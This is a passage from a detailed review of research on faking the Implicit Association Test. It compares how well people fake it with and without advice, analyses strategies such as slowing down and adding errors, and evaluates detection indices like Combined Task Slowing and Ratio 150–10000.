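The IAT is fairly consistently harder to fake than questionnaires, though how much harder depends on how one measures it. Steffens found the IAT much less susceptible to faking than questionnaires about the same traits. On the questionnaires, people also faked traits they had not been asked to fake.

McDaniel and colleagues' students took a ten-item questionnaire for each trait as well as the two IATs. When they faked, their average questionnaire scores rose by 1.6 standard deviations for extraversion and 1.1 for conscientiousness, compared with 1.2 and 0.1 on the IATs. The fakers averaged 46 out of a possible 50 on the extraversion questionnaire, so the maximum may have limited how far they could raise their scores. Faking also changed the students' rank order more on the questionnaires than on the IATs. Honest and faked extraversion scores correlated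 .08 on the questionnaire and .29 on the IAT. For conscientiousness, the correlations were .22 and .50, the latter being about what one would expect from two honest sittings of an IAT. All of these correlations are rough because there were only 29 students.

Part of this advantage may come from noise in IAT scores, which inflates their standard deviation and so makes a shift divided by it look smaller. If two honest sittings correlate at .50, only half of the variance reflects stable differences between people. The standard deviation of those stable differences on the extraversion IAT would then be about 0.26 instead of 0.37, and the shift of 0.43 would equal 1.6 standard deviations, the same as the uncorrected figure for the questionnaire. Correcting the questionnaire's figure would raise it too, but by less, because questionnaires are usually more reliable. So for extraversion, fakers may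 be able to shift their scores by fairly similar amounts on the two kinds of test, relative to the real differences between people. The correction would matter little for the conscientiousness IAT, on which fakers barely shifted their scores.

The 2011 experiment produced a similar ranking. Its participants also filled in the Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale, a standard questionnaire, and the groups' scores diverged as instructed on both measures. The interaction between group and occasion was very large for both, with a partial eta squared (roughly, the share of variance it accounts for once other effects are set aside) of .80 for the questionnaire and .69 for the IAT. Once people have had advice and several attempts, an IAT is only modestly harder to fake than a questionnaire.

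### Why the experiments disagree

Comparing the shifts makes the role of advice clear. The figures allow for the change that occurs when people retake the test honestly, except those from McDaniel and colleagues, who had no retest group.

| Experiment and direction | Strategy given | Earlier IATs, at least | Shift in D |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDaniel and colleagues, extraverted, faked first | no | 0 | 0.30 |
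| McDaniel and colleagues, extraverted, honest first | no | 2 | 0.56 |
| Brown, Gray and Snowden, English acting Welsh | no | 1 | 0.33 |
| Brown, Gray and Snowden, Welsh acting English | no | 1 | 0.50 |
| Röhner and colleagues (2013), extraverted | no | 1 | 0.37 |
| Röhner and colleagues (2013), introverted | no | 1 | 0.45 |
| Röhner and colleagues (2013), extraverted | yes | 2 | 0.80 |
| Röhner and colleagues (2013), introverted | yes | 2 | 0.85 |
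| Cvencek and colleagues, men acting as women | yes | 1 | 0.84 |
| Cvencek and colleagues, women acting as men | yes | 1 | 0.93 |

Without a strategy, successful groups shifted their scores by roughly 0.3 to 0.55, enough to bring a moderate score of 0.50 close to zero. With a strategy, groups shifted their scores by 0.8 or more, enough to take even a strong score of 0.70 past zero. On the brief doping IAT, students advised by Schindler and colleagues shifted their scores by about 1.5 when they faked approval.

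Advice on how to fake is the best-supported explanation for why some people who try to fake an IAT score succeed and others don't. Comparisons between experiments are only loose evidence for this, since the topics and people differ, but Stieger and colleagues varied the wording of the instruction within one experiment and also found that advice helped.

Experience with the test also helps people fake it, which explains why people who weren't told how to fake failed in the early studies but often succeeded when they had already taken an honest baseline test. The evidence is thinner than for advice, and it doesn't show how experience helps. People probably notice for themselves that one of the combined tasks feels harder, which is half of what the advice would have told them. Inexperience protects an examiner only against people who come unprepared, because anybody can take an IAT on the Project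 Implicit website beforehand.

The direction of faking matters mainly for people without advice on how to fake. They find it easier to weaken or reverse a usual association than to exaggerate it. This may also have contributed to the early failures, since making a good impression often means exaggerating. More practice in faking, as opposed to experience with the test, probably helps people exaggerate, but the only evidence is weak and comes from the 2011 experiment. Novel attitudes are easier to fake, for reasons that may barely apply to established ones.

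These conditions don't explain why people failed to fake the conscientiousness IAT in two languages, even after taking it honestly. People also differ in how well they can fake. Röhner's 2013 dissertation, *Faking the Implicit Association Test (IAT)*, examined general intelligence, processing speed and concentration, and found that some of these abilities affected success.

Nobody seems to have repeated the full five-occasion design with a fresh sample. Röhner's *List of Publications* (2025) includes a manuscript in preparation with Shahar and Yovel on faking a questionnaire-based IAT, which uses questionnaire statements as the items to sort. A large experiment that randomly assigned people to fake their first IAT with or without a strategy would be more useful. The claim that first-time respondents cannot fake does not separate two obstacles, never having seen the test and not knowing what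 to do, and advice might well remove both.

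## What fakers do to the score: slowing, speeding up and making errors

Telling people to slow down helps them fake an IAT, but people without that advice have to find their own method. In the 2013 extraversion study, Röhner and colleagues used the scoring rule to work out everything a faker could do, then checked which of these methods fakers used and which helped.

### Eight ways to move a D score

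To lower her D score, a person has to raise the congruent mean or reduce the incongruent one. She can do either by changing her speed or the number of errors she makes, since every error adds a time penalty. That gives four strategies for faking low, and reversing each gives four for faking high.

| Blocks | To lower the score | To raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Congruent | slow down; make more errors | speed up; make fewer errors |
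| Incongruent | speed up; make fewer errors | slow down; make more errors |

The honest respondent from the earlier example averaged 700 ms in the congruent block and 850 ms in the incongruent one, with a standard deviation of 300 ms and a D of 0.50. Suppose she wants to look introverted. She slows down to 1,000 ms in the congruent block and manages to speed up to 800 ms in the incongruent block, and her standard deviation rises to 350 ms. Her new score is (800 − 1,000)/350 = −0.57. She has gone from moderately extraverted to moderately introverted by the Project Implicit cut-offs. Slowing down accounts for 300 ms of the 350 ms change in the gap between the two means.

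She could slow down much more, but each further delay would change her score less, because the standard deviation grows along with the gap. The table keeps her incongruent mean at 800 ms and her scatter within each block at about 335 ms, which is what the faked example implies.

| Congruent mean | Standard deviation | D |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ms | 350 ms | −0.57 |
| 1,300 ms | 418 ms | −1.20 |
| 1,800 ms | 602 ms | −1.66 |
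| 2,800 ms | 1,055 ms | −1.90 |
| 4,800 ms | 2,028 ms | −1.97 |

The first extra 300 ms lowers the score by about 0.62, but the last extra 2,000 ms lowers it by only 0.08. These figures also somewhat overstate what most fakers could achieve, because few people can respond slowly and steadily at the same time. If the scatter of response times in the congruent block were always half their mean, slowing down could not bring the faker's score much below −1.63. Responses longer than 10 seconds do not help either, because the scoring procedure drops those trials.

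She would have to make many errors to change her score much. Suppose the penalty is 600 ms per error and she makes ten percentage points more errors in the congruent block. The block mean rises by 0.10 × 600 = 60 ms. Compared with her honest times, this narrows the gap from 150 to 90 ms and lowers D from 0.50 to about 0.3. To add 300 ms through errors alone, she would have to raise her error rate in that block by 50 percentage points. If she makes the same extra errors in both blocks, the penalties cancel out, but the errors still add scatter, which moves her score slightly towards zero but can't take it past zero.

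Making *fewer* errors helps even less. Participants in the 2013 study made errors on about 5% of trials at baseline, so eliminating all of them from one task would save roughly 30 ms. People have more room to speed up, although the ordinary instructions already ask them to respond as fast as they can. Röhner and colleagues argue that people may not respond at full speed until they have a reason to, and that practice makes them faster anyway.

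### The first test, with 84 people

For each strategy, Röhner and colleagues calculated how far each person had moved from their own baseline, then an AUC for how well that change separated fakers from the retest group. A high AUC means that fakers typically used the strategy. To see whether the strategy worked, the researchers also correlated its use with faking success, measured as D change in the instructed direction.

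People who faked introversion without advice slowed down (AUC .89) and made more errors (AUC .96) in the congruent blocks. Their overall error rate rose from 5% to 34%, while the other two groups stayed below 7%. Slowing down correlated with faking success (r = .52), but making errors did not (r = −.28, which could be chance in a group of 28).

People who faked extraversion without advice seemed to use a different strategy. They sped up in the congruent blocks (.73), and this too correlated with success (also r = .73). They did not clearly slow down in the incongruent blocks (.63), although that would have been easier. The article's explanation is that naive fakers work on the congruent task because its meaning is obvious. They would need to understand how the test works to see why slowing down on "self + introversion" makes a person look *more* extraverted.

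Advice to do one task slowly and the other fast changed this, though fakers mostly followed only the advice to slow down. Those faking introversion slowed down in the congruent blocks (.78), and those faking extraversion did so in the incongruent blocks (.82). Speeding up no longer distinguished either group from honest people. But it correlated with success among the informed people faking introversion (r = .70, against .10 in the control group), so the few who managed it probably benefited. The extra errors also disappeared, leaving informed fakers with error rates of about 7%, apparently because they knew that changing their speed was enough and saw no reason to press the wrong key.

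With 28 people per group, the study had only about a one in three chance of detecting a medium-sized correlation. Its null results are therefore weak evidence that no correlation exists, and the contrast between the two directions of faking is also weakly supported.

### The same questions with 750 people

In 2022, Röhner and colleagues tested the eight strategies again on their 750 participants, who came from three unpublished data sets that used the same extraversion IAT. None of the fakers received any advice.

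Both faking groups succeeded on average. The fake-high mean rose from 0.19 to 0.50, and the control group's mean stayed at 0.21. The fake-low mean fell by 0.44, once one corrects the misprinted minus sign on its baseline. Another article confirms the correction. In *Lying on the Dissection Table*, Röhner and colleagues report baseline means of 0.35, 0.21 and 0.12 for three extraversion data sets of 197, 260 and 293 people, who add up to 750 and are apparently the same participants. Their average is 0.21. The three group means in the 2022 article also average 0.21 if the fake-low baseline is +0.24, but only 0.05 if it is −0.24. (The two articles score the IAT slightly differently, which could hardly explain a gap of that size.)

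The next table gives the results for each strategy. The last column is included because the measures of behavior and success partly overlap. The mean for the congruent blocks is part of the formula for D, so an honest person who happens to be slower in those blocks the second time will also get a lower D. A strategy therefore counts as helping fakers only if its correlation with the change in D is clearly higher for them than for the control group.

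| Behavior | AUC | Correlation with success, fakers | Same correlation, control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Faking low** | | | |
| Slower in congruent blocks | .84 | .51 | .36 |
| More errors in congruent blocks | .84 | .03 | .20 |
| Faster in incongruent blocks | .37 | .41 | .47 |
| Fewer errors in incongruent blocks | .29 | .23 | .05 |
| **Faking high** | | | |
| Slower in incongruent blocks | .70 | .64 | .47 |
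| More errors in incongruent blocks | .70 | .37 | .05 |
| Faster in congruent blocks | .51 | .41 | .36 |
| Fewer errors in congruent blocks | .49 | .16 | .20 |

Both groups slowed down, each in the task where it helps, and slowing was more strongly associated with success in both groups than in the control group. For faking low, the difference between .51 and .36 is reliable but not overwhelming. The article gives p = .002, but the test statistic reported with it (z = 2.05) corresponds to about .02.

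The researchers also tried a measure of success that overlaps less with the behavior. They call it an interaction effect, but within any one group it amounts to the second D score, with the sign reversed for people faking low, so it no longer includes the baseline times. On this measure, slowing down in the congruent blocks correlated .50 with success among the low fakers and −.03 in the control group, which is stronger evidence that slowing helps than the earlier measure gave. Extra errors were still almost unrelated to success among the low fakers (r = .04).

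The main surprise is that speeding up in the congruent blocks did not distinguish the fake-high group from honest people. The AUC was .51, no better than chance, although the 2013 study had found that naive people fake extraversion this way. Honest people get faster with practice, and fakers sped up no more than they did. Slowing down in the incongruent blocks did distinguish fakers, which the 2013 study had clearly found only among people who had received advice. So naive fakers probably don't work only on the congruent task. Many people find the right task to slow down in without instructions, whether or not they can explain why it works.

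Detection was clearly easier for low fakers than for high fakers. (The 2022 article sometimes describes an AUC as the percentage of people classified correctly, which it is not.) The results were stable when the researchers split the sample randomly into five parts. That rules out a lucky sample, but it is little evidence that the results would hold for other IATs, because all five parts used the same test and instructions and nearly all participants were students.

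### Why the extra errors did not help

Making more errors in the congruent blocks should lower the score, and low fakers made many more errors there. But people who added more of these errors were no more successful than people who added few. The correlation was even slightly lower than in the control group (p = .03).

The 2013 article suggests that these people made errors everywhere, and the correlations between behaviors in the 2022 data strongly support this. Among low fakers, making more errors in the congruent blocks correlated −.84 with making fewer in the incongruent blocks. Somebody who added errors in one task nearly always added them in the other, so the penalties largely cancelled out. Among high fakers the correlation was −.29, about the same as in the control group (−.32). High fakers treated the two tasks differently, and their extra errors were associated with successful faking.

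This also suggests a better explanation for the odd AUC of .29 in the table, which means that low fakers were much less likely than honest people to reduce their errors in the incongruent blocks. Röhner and colleagues attribute this to practice, which helps honest people most in the harder task. Practice may contribute, but given the correlation of −.84, it seems likely that many fakers were making more mistakes in that task as well.

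The low fakers' slowing was not very selective either. Those who slowed down in the congruent blocks also tended to slow down in the incongruent ones (r = .74), and this correlation was weaker among honest people (.46) and high fakers (.25). General disruption of this kind can pull scores towards zero but can't reverse them, so it could account for at most 0.24 of the group's 0.44 drop from a starting score of 0.24. At least some of the low fakers must have treated the two kinds of block differently.

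Naive low fakers may have added errors to both tasks because they thought errors would lower their score. Steffens found in 2004 that naive participants believe errors affect the result, as mistakes do in most games and exams. Röhner and colleagues thought it unlikely that the mental effort of faking caused the errors, because error rates rose only among naive low fakers. Faking extraversion presumably takes effort too, so error rates should also have risen there if effort were the cause.

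The cover story may also have encouraged errors. The low fakers were supposed to avoid an unattractive job, and doing badly on the whole test is a sensible way to do that. The high fakers wanted their job, so they had reason to look competent. The design therefore confounds the direction of faking with the motive for it. Fiedler and Bluemke's participants also needed to weaken or reverse an expected association, but they wanted to make a good impression by appearing unprejudiced, and their error rates did not rise. Some of them had received advice, which weakens the comparison. An experiment in which people fake introversion to get a job they want, such as night-time archivist, would separate the two explanations.

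The low fakers could have lowered their scores a lot by making all their extra errors in the congruent blocks. If the 2013 error rates describe the combined blocks, these fakers raised their error rate by about 29 percentage points across the two tasks, which would have been 58 points in the congruent blocks alone. At 600 ms per error, this would have added about 350 ms to the congruent mean, enough to move the honest respondent's score from 0.50 to below zero without any deliberate slowing.

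### Trying to fake and succeeding

Errors in the congruent blocks are therefore good evidence that somebody is trying to fake a low score, but weak evidence that the attempt worked. This matters because only successful faking changes how people rank. An examiner who excludes everyone with many errors will remove some people whose scores barely moved, and may keep a careful faker who slowed down in one task and made no mistakes.

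Some behavior that goes with successful faking is also no use for detecting it. Low fakers who reduced their errors in the incongruent blocks tended to succeed (r = .23, against .05 in the control group), but honest people also make fewer errors on a second test. The same probably applies to speeding up in those blocks, which correlated .33 with success on the measure based on the second score (−.07 in the control group) but had an AUC well below .50. A faker who could get faster and more accurate in these blocks would look like somebody who had practiced.

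High fakers' attempts matched their results more closely, since both slowing down and making errors in the incongruent blocks were associated with success. These may not be independent strategies, because the people who slowed down most in those blocks also tended to make the most additional errors (r = .52, compared with .11 in the control group). If the response times include the time it takes to correct a wrong key press, errors automatically lengthen them, which would explain some of this correlation.

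The 2022 article concludes that errors contribute most to identifying fakers, based partly on logistic regressions, which estimate how each behavior changes the odds that a person is a faker when the other behaviors are held constant. For faking low, each extra error in the congruent blocks multiplied the odds by 1.25, whereas each unit of slowing multiplied them by only 1.01. But the unit of slowing appears to be one millisecond. If so, slowing down by 100 ms would multiply the odds by about 2.7, as much as four or five extra errors, though this figure is rough because the published coefficient is heavily rounded. The regression therefore doesn't establish that errors are the better clue, and the two behaviors had the same AUC when used separately.

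Combining the behaviors improved detection only slightly. The researchers trained decision trees on weighted combinations of slowing, errors and Combined Task Slowing, the index that Cvencek and colleagues had proposed. The trees reached an AUC of .85 for faking low and .71 for faking high, compared with .84 and .70 for the best single behaviors. Another published index, Ratio 150–10000, did not detect faking in either direction. Classifiers trained on each person's individual responses have more information to use.

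### Reliability and agreement with the questionnaire

Faking low also made the scores less consistent. Split-half reliability, the agreement between scores from two halves of the trials, fell from .85 at baseline to .66 in the fake-low group. It hardly changed in the control group (.83 and .84) and rose slightly in the fake-high group (.78 to .82).

The drop in reliability understates how much noise was added, because the low fakers' scores also became more spread out, and a wider spread normally raises reliability. Their noise variance (one minus the reliability, multiplied by the variance of the scores) rose from about 0.03 to 0.10, while the rest of the variance barely changed. Scattered errors would have this effect, because the penalties fall on some trials and not others. So would starting to slow down halfway through a block, or forgetting which task to slow down in.

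Pooling the groups hides the problem. Reliability across all 750 people was .82 both times, and in the 2013 study it rose from .86 at baseline to .97 after the fakers had received advice. When some people push their scores up and others push theirs down, scores vary so much between people that the two halves of the test correlate very strongly. High reliability in a mixed sample is therefore no evidence that people answered honestly.

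The IAT's correlation with the extraversion questionnaire also fell, from .22 to .01 among low fakers and from .39 to .17 among high fakers, but stayed about the same in the control group (.23 and .21). The fakers had instructions to fake the questionnaire too, so the .01 is a correlation between two faked scores and doesn't show that a faked IAT contains no information about how extraverted the person is. The low fakers who looked most introverted on the IAT were not the ones who looked most introverted on the questionnaire, which is unsurprising if faking a timed sorting task and faking answers to a list of statements take different skills. Measuring how much information about extraversion the faked IAT retains would require correlating it with the questionnaire that the same people filled in honestly at baseline.

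## Detecting and correcting faked scores from slowed responses

Fiedler and Bluemke (2005) showed IAT experts the results of 24 people and asked them to pick out the half who had faked. Agosta, Ghirardi and colleagues (2010) report in *Detecting Fakers of the autobiographical IAT* that the experts failed. Fiedler and Bluemke concluded that identifying fakers was "virtually impossible", but Cvencek and colleagues later disputed this.

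A mean response time of 1,000 ms in one block is weak evidence of faking by itself, because many honest people are that slow. It is stronger evidence if the same person averaged 700 ms when she had no reason to fake. Cvencek and colleagues therefore looked for an index that compares a suspect test with a baseline.

### Choosing among five indices

They used data from their 47 students, who took three gender-identity IATs and followed instructions to fake one of them by slowing down. Each candidate index is a mean response time in the faked test minus a mean response time in an honest one. The table shows each index for the respondent from the earlier example, who averaged 700 and 850 ms honestly and 1,000 and 800 ms when she faked introversion. It assumes she averaged 700 ms in the single-category blocks. The last column gives the result if she had honestly repeated her baseline times.

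| Index | Time in the suspect test | Time subtracted from it | When faking | When honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | slower combined task | slower combined task | 150 ms | 0 ms |
| b | faster combined task | faster combined task | 100 ms | 0 ms |
| c | average of combined tasks | average of single-category blocks | 200 ms | 75 ms |
| d | slower combined task | faster combined task | 300 ms | 150 ms |
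| e | average of combined tasks | average of combined tasks | 125 ms | 0 ms |

Index d, Combined Task Slowing (CTS), is 1,000 − 700 = 300 ms (0.30 seconds) for this respondent. "Slower" and "faster" refer to whichever task was slower or faster for that person in that test, so an examiner can compute CTS without knowing whether she was trying to raise or lower her score.

Cvencek and colleagues chose CTS because it best predicted faking success, measured as the change in D. The evidence for this was strong among students who faked their second IAT but weak among those who faked their third (p = .16). They had expected index a to predict best, since it compares like with like, and they say they don't know why CTS did better.

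Simple arithmetic probably explains much of it. Write S and F for the slower and faster combined tasks, with 1 for the baseline and 2 for the faked test. When a faker reverses her score, the gap between the tasks changes by

(S1 − F1) + (S2 − F2)

For the example this is 150 + 200 = 350 ms. CTS is S2 − F1, and both terms appear in the formula with the same signs. Index a is S2 − S1, and its second term has the opposite sign in the formula. When honest people repeat the test and the same task stays slower, the change equals index b minus index a, the two indices that predicted honest changes in the study. So CTS partly predicts successful faking because it shares terms with the measure of success.

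This overlap doesn't undermine the use of CTS to tell fakers from honest people, because that task doesn't involve the change in D. But it does mean the other candidates may detect faking about as well. In their 2013 extraversion study, Röhner and colleagues found that indices a, c and e also identified people faking introversion, with or without advice, and people faking extraversion with advice.

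Including the baseline gap also has a disadvantage, because the honest respondent gets a CTS of 150 ms without slowing down. Someone with a very strong association, who honestly averages 700 and 1,100 ms, would get 400 ms and look more suspicious than the faker.

Cvencek and colleagues also looked for traces in error rates and in changes of speed or accuracy from one trial to the next, but found none systematically related to faking success. The lack of a trace in errors isn't surprising, because the researchers had told the students to change only their speed. Naive fakers do leave such a trace when they try to look introverted.

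### How well CTS detects fakers

In the gender-identity data, CTS separated faked from honest tests with an AUC of .80. That figure is probably slightly too high because the researchers chose the index using data from the same 47 people, so they then applied it to data from other laboratories.

Cvencek and colleagues computed CTS for Fiedler and Bluemke's data, in which Germans tried to appear unprejudiced against Turks, without knowing who had faked. In the third experiment, the only one with an honest comparison group, the AUC was .86, so the records contained usable information that the experts had missed. However, one of that experiment's two faking groups reportedly took no baseline test, and Cvencek and colleagues don't explain how they computed CTS for it.

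The results were weaker in the Welsh and English data. Participants were told to respond as the other nationality but not told how, and the AUC was only .62, not significantly better than chance (p = .07). CTS was also only weakly related to how far these participants shifted their scores (r = .27, compared with .62 to .72 in the three Turkish experiments).

Cvencek and colleagues summarize these results by writing that CTS correctly classified 75% of the people who faked deliberately, but the 75% is a weighted average of four AUCs (.82 and .78 for the students' second and third IATs, and .86 and .62 for the other two data sets). The share of fakers an examiner catches depends on her cut-off, so it can't be read from an AUC alone. If CTS followed bell curves of equal width among fakers and honest people, then with an AUC of .75 she could catch about 68% of fakers while wrongly flagging 32%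 of honest people. With a cut-off that flagged only 5% of honest people, she would catch about a quarter of the fakers.

### Prisoners with a reason to fake

The remaining reanalysis used data from men who had a real motive to fake. Brown, Gray and Snowden had tested 33 prisoners convicted of sexual offences against children and 48 convicted of other serious offences. The men first took an IAT about flowers and insects, which they had no reason to fake and which served as the baseline for CTS. They then took an IAT that measured whether they associated sex more strongly with adults or with children.

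CTS distinguished the two groups of offenders with an AUC of .65, and the sexual IAT score did so with an AUC of .66. Nobody knew who had faked, so the .65 measures how well CTS predicts a man's offence. Faking would explain the result, but so would anything else that slowed these men on this particular test, such as distress at its content. Fifteen of the 33 denied their offence and presumably had the strongest motive to fake. Comparing their CTS with that of the other 18 would have been more informative, but the article doesn't report that comparison.

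### Correcting a faked score

Cvencek and colleagues went on to use CTS to estimate what a faker's score would have been. Their formula, with CTS in seconds, is

adjusted D = 0.57 × D − 1.39 × (CTS − 0.10)

Multiplying D by 0.57 allows for the tendency of extreme scores to become milder on a retest. The 1.39 is the slope from regressing faking success on CTS, so each additional second of CTS went with a shift of 1.39 in D. The 0.10 is the CTS at which the researchers expected no shift.

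The formula only makes sense if faking raises D. The example respondent wanted to look introverted, so the examiner first has to reverse the sign of her scores. Her faked score becomes 0.57 and her honest score −0.50. The adjusted score is

0.57 × 0.57 − 1.39 × (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.32 − 0.28 ≈ 0.05

The correction has removed about half the distortion. She no longer looks introverted, but she still looks less extraverted than she did at baseline, when she was a moderate extravert.

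To do this, the examiner had to know which way she was faking. If he had assumed she was trying to look *extraverted*, he would have left her score at −0.57, and the formula would have given −0.60, even further from her honest score of +0.50 in this coding. The direction may be easy to know when someone applies for a sales job, but it is harder for traits where applicants could reasonably disagree about what the employer wants.

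The correction also changes honest scores, although Cvencek and colleagues intended it to leave their average unchanged. If the respondent had honestly repeated her baseline times, the correction for faking introversion would have reduced her extraversion score from 0.50 to about 0.35. This matters more if the examiner interprets a score as weak or moderate than if he only ranks people.

A more serious problem is that people can slow down without successfully faking. Suppose the respondent slows down by 300 ms in both tasks, averaging 1,000 and 1,150 ms, but her D stays at 0.50. Her CTS is 0.45 seconds, and the correction for faking introversion raises her extraversion score to 0.77. Her attempt had no effect on her score, so the correction overstates her extraversion. Röhner and colleagues warned against this in 2013 because CTS was not significantly related to faking success in three of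 their four conditions. In their larger 2022 data set, CTS was weakly related to success among people faking introversion (r = .17) and moderately related among those faking extraversion (r = .36).

The size of the correction is also uncertain. The coefficient averages 1.39 but ranged from 0.86 to 2.94 across samples. With the faker's CTS of 0.30, the correction would range from subtracting 0.17 to subtracting 0.59.

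### What the correction gained

Cvencek and colleagues tested the formula by correlating scores with the group a person belonged to, such as male or female, Welsh or English.

| Data | Honest scores | Faked scores | Adjusted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender identity, second IAT | .79 | .01 | .52 |
| Gender identity, third IAT | .75 | −.09 | .35 |
| Welsh and English | .67 | .05 | .16 |
| Weighted average | .72 | .00 | .32 |

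Adjusting the scores recovers some, but far from all, of the lost information. Group membership accounts for about 52% of the variance in scores when the correlation is .72, and about 10% when it is .32. The improvement in the Welsh and English data was small, and the adjusted correlation there could be due to chance (p = .14).

Even these gains may be overstated. The two groups in each study faked in opposite directions, so correcting for faking means raising one group's scores and lowering the other's. The article doesn't make clear how the researchers handled this in calculating the correlations. If they used each person's group to decide the direction, the adjusted scores would include information about group membership, which would increase the correlation even if CTS revealed nothing about faking.

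This problem does not arise in the Turkish data, because everyone there faked in the same direction. In the three experiments, adjustment raised the correlation between faked and baseline scores from .14 to .39, from .26 to .48 and from .11 to .25. However, CTS includes the person's faster time at baseline, so the adjusted and baseline scores share some data and would probably correlate for that reason alone.

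In all these experiments, the baseline was an honest run of the same test. An examiner who had one could ignore the faked test and use the baseline score, which correlated .72 with group membership. The correction is only useful when the baseline comes from a different test, as it did only in the prisoner data. In those data, adjustment increased the correlation between IAT score and type of offence from .28 to .41. But CTS alone predicted the type of offence about as well as the IAT score did, so combining the two would be expected to help whether or not CTS reflected faking.

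### An index that needs only one test

Agosta and colleagues proposed a way to detect faking without a baseline in the autobiographical IAT, which tests which of two events a person experienced, such as a Christmas in Paris or one in London. Honest people respond about as fast in the congruent combined block as in the single-category blocks. Fakers slow down in the combined blocks but usually not in the single-category ones, presumably because they don't think these matter.

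The resulting index, Ratio 150–10000, takes its name from its first step. The examiner

1. drops responses faster than 150 ms or slower than 10,000 ms;
2. replaces the time on each error trial with the block mean plus 600 ms;
3. divides the mean of the faster combined block by the mean of the single-category blocks that use the same key assignments.

A result above 1.08 counts as faking. Honest people averaged 0.94 and fakers 1.3. The AUC was .88, and the cut-off classified 82.4% of people correctly. Unlike the 75% for CTS, the 82.4% is a percentage of people.

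That percentage comes from a selected sample, though. Agosta and colleagues compared 50 honest participants whose true memory the test had identified with 58 fakers who had reversed their result. In the three experiments that supplied the data, 106 people had tried to fake, so the analysis left out the 48 who failed. Leaving them out is defensible for a memory test, because the test still detects the true memory of people who fail to fake it. But the analysis therefore tested the index only on fakers who had changed their response times enough to reverse the result.

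The researchers checked more carefully than many do that the index would work on new data. A cut-off chosen on the holiday tests correctly classified 79.8% of people who took tests about playing cards, and a cut-off chosen on the card tests correctly classified 75.3% of those who took the holiday tests. They also addressed the worry that anxious suspects might respond slowly and be mistaken for fakers. In earlier data, 25 drivers who had lost their licences for drink-driving believed that the test would help decide whether they got them back. They averaged 1,984 ms in the combined blocks, and a control group with nothing at stake averaged 1,995 ms.

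A faker who knows about the index could also slow down in the single-category blocks. This would probably be hard to notice, judging by Agosta and colleagues' own figures, although they argue that it would make those blocks abnormally slow. In one card experiment, fakers who had received advice averaged 1,313 ms in the faster combined block. Leaving error penalties aside, they would need to average about 1,220 ms in the single-category blocks to keep their ratio below 1.08. Honest people averaged 1,184 ms there, with a standard deviation of 270 ms, so 1,220 ms would look ordinary.

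### The two indices on an extraversion test

The next table lists the AUCs for both indices. Cvencek and colleagues could not have used the Ratio on their own data because they omitted most of the single-category blocks from the later tests.

| Data | Strategy given | CTS | Ratio 150–10000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cvencek and colleagues, gender identity | yes | .80 | – |
| Agosta and colleagues, successful fakers | mostly | .75 | .88 |
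| Röhner and colleagues (2013), introverted | no | .89 | .24 |
| Röhner and colleagues (2013), extraverted | no | .55 | .42 |
| Röhner and colleagues (2013), introverted | yes | .73 | .52 |
| Röhner and colleagues (2013), extraverted | yes | .81 | .43 |
| Röhner and colleagues (2022), introverted | no | .82 | .45 |
| Röhner and colleagues (2022), extraverted | no | .70 | .43 |

The Ratio failed on the extraversion IAT in every condition, including among people who had received much the same advice as Agosta's fakers. The 2022 data came from 750 participants, so a small sample can't explain the failure. Röhner and colleagues suggest that the index may only suit autobiographical tests, and the way it works makes this plausible. Someone with a typical extraversion score of about 0.2 might average 700 ms in the congruent block, 760 ms in the incongruent block and 700 ms in the single-category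 blocks. Her honest ratio is 700/700 = 1.00. If she fakes introversion by slowing down to 1,000 ms in the congruent block, the incongruent block becomes the faster one, and her ratio only rises to 760/700 = 1.09. If she fakes extraversion by slowing down in the incongruent block, the congruent block is still the faster one and her ratio stays at 1.00.

So the Ratio can reveal this kind of faking only when the honest gap between the two combined blocks is large and the faker reverses it. Honest people in Agosta's ten-card experiment had a gap of 684 ms, more than ten times the gap in this example. But detection may fail even on autobiographical tests. Agosta and Sartori (2013), in *The autobiographical IAT*, acknowledge that Hu and colleagues found no significant difference between fakers and honest people on these indices.

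The AUC of .24 is odd because it is far below chance. Naive people faking introversion in 2013, who made errors on about a third of trials, had lower ratios than honest people, which suggests that they were slow or careless in the single-category blocks too.

### Slowing is only one strategy

CTS works much better than the Ratio. Its formula uses the slower task of the suspect test, whichever that is, so a person who slows down from 760 to 1,000 ms in the incongruent block gets a CTS of 300 ms, just like one who slows down to 1,000 ms in the congruent block. Röhner and colleagues objected in 2013 that CTS measures slowing in the block that was faster at baseline, usually the congruent one, where slowing would lower the score of someone trying to raise it. But the 2022 data show that CTS tracks slowing in either block. It correlated .98 with slowing in the congruent blocks among people faking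 introversion and .86 with slowing in the incongruent blocks among people faking extraversion.

A better objection is that CTS misses people who fake without slowing down. If the same person speeds up from 700 to 600 ms in the congruent block and stays at 760 ms in the other, her D rises from 0.20 to about 0.53, assuming the standard deviation stays near 300 ms. Her CTS is 60 ms, the same as if she had honestly repeated her baseline times. Naive people faking extraversion in 2013 seemed to use this strategy, and CTS could not reliably identify them (.55). It could identify them after they had learned to slow down in one of the tasks (.81).

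Cvencek and colleagues acknowledge that CTS may misclassify people who use another strategy. An examiner can't tell from a good AUC in an experiment whether the index will work on his own applicants, some of whom may have read advice online. Advice alone doesn't explain how well CTS works, since it did poorly with naive fakers in the Welsh and English study (.62) but well with naive people faking introversion in 2022 (.82).

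### The cost of a baseline

CTS requires an honest test from the same person. Researchers can easily get one in an experiment, where participants fake only when asked. But a job applicant who wants to look extraverted has the same reason to fake both tests, and if she slows down equally in both, much of the difference between them disappears.

Cvencek and colleagues address this by using a test on a neutral subject, such as the flowers and insects. But IATs use different words or pictures, and some take longer to sort than others. If the sexual words and photographs in the prison study took everyone 100 ms longer to sort than the flowers did, every man's CTS would rise by 100 ms, and the correction would subtract a further 0.14 from his score. An examiner could allow for this by measuring the usual difference between the two tests in honest people, but individuals would still vary around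 it. Röhner and colleagues raise this problem and doubt that examiners can sensibly compare scores across IATs.

A baseline may also make faking easier, because even a test about flowers gives people practice with the two combined tasks. Cvencek and colleagues found that CTS worked even better (AUC .88) when they used the second honest test as the baseline, but that version requires three IATs and gives people who want to fake more practice.

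## Detecting faking with decision models, classifiers and brain recordings

Indices such as CTS measure how slowly a person responded, but not why. Someone who averages 1,000 ms in the congruent block may find the words hard to sort, may be checking each answer, or may know the answer at once and wait before pressing the key. A weak association makes the words hard to sort, whereas a faker presumably checks or waits. If researchers could separate these causes, they might be able to recognise a faked score and even recover the honest one.

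### Three causes of a slow response

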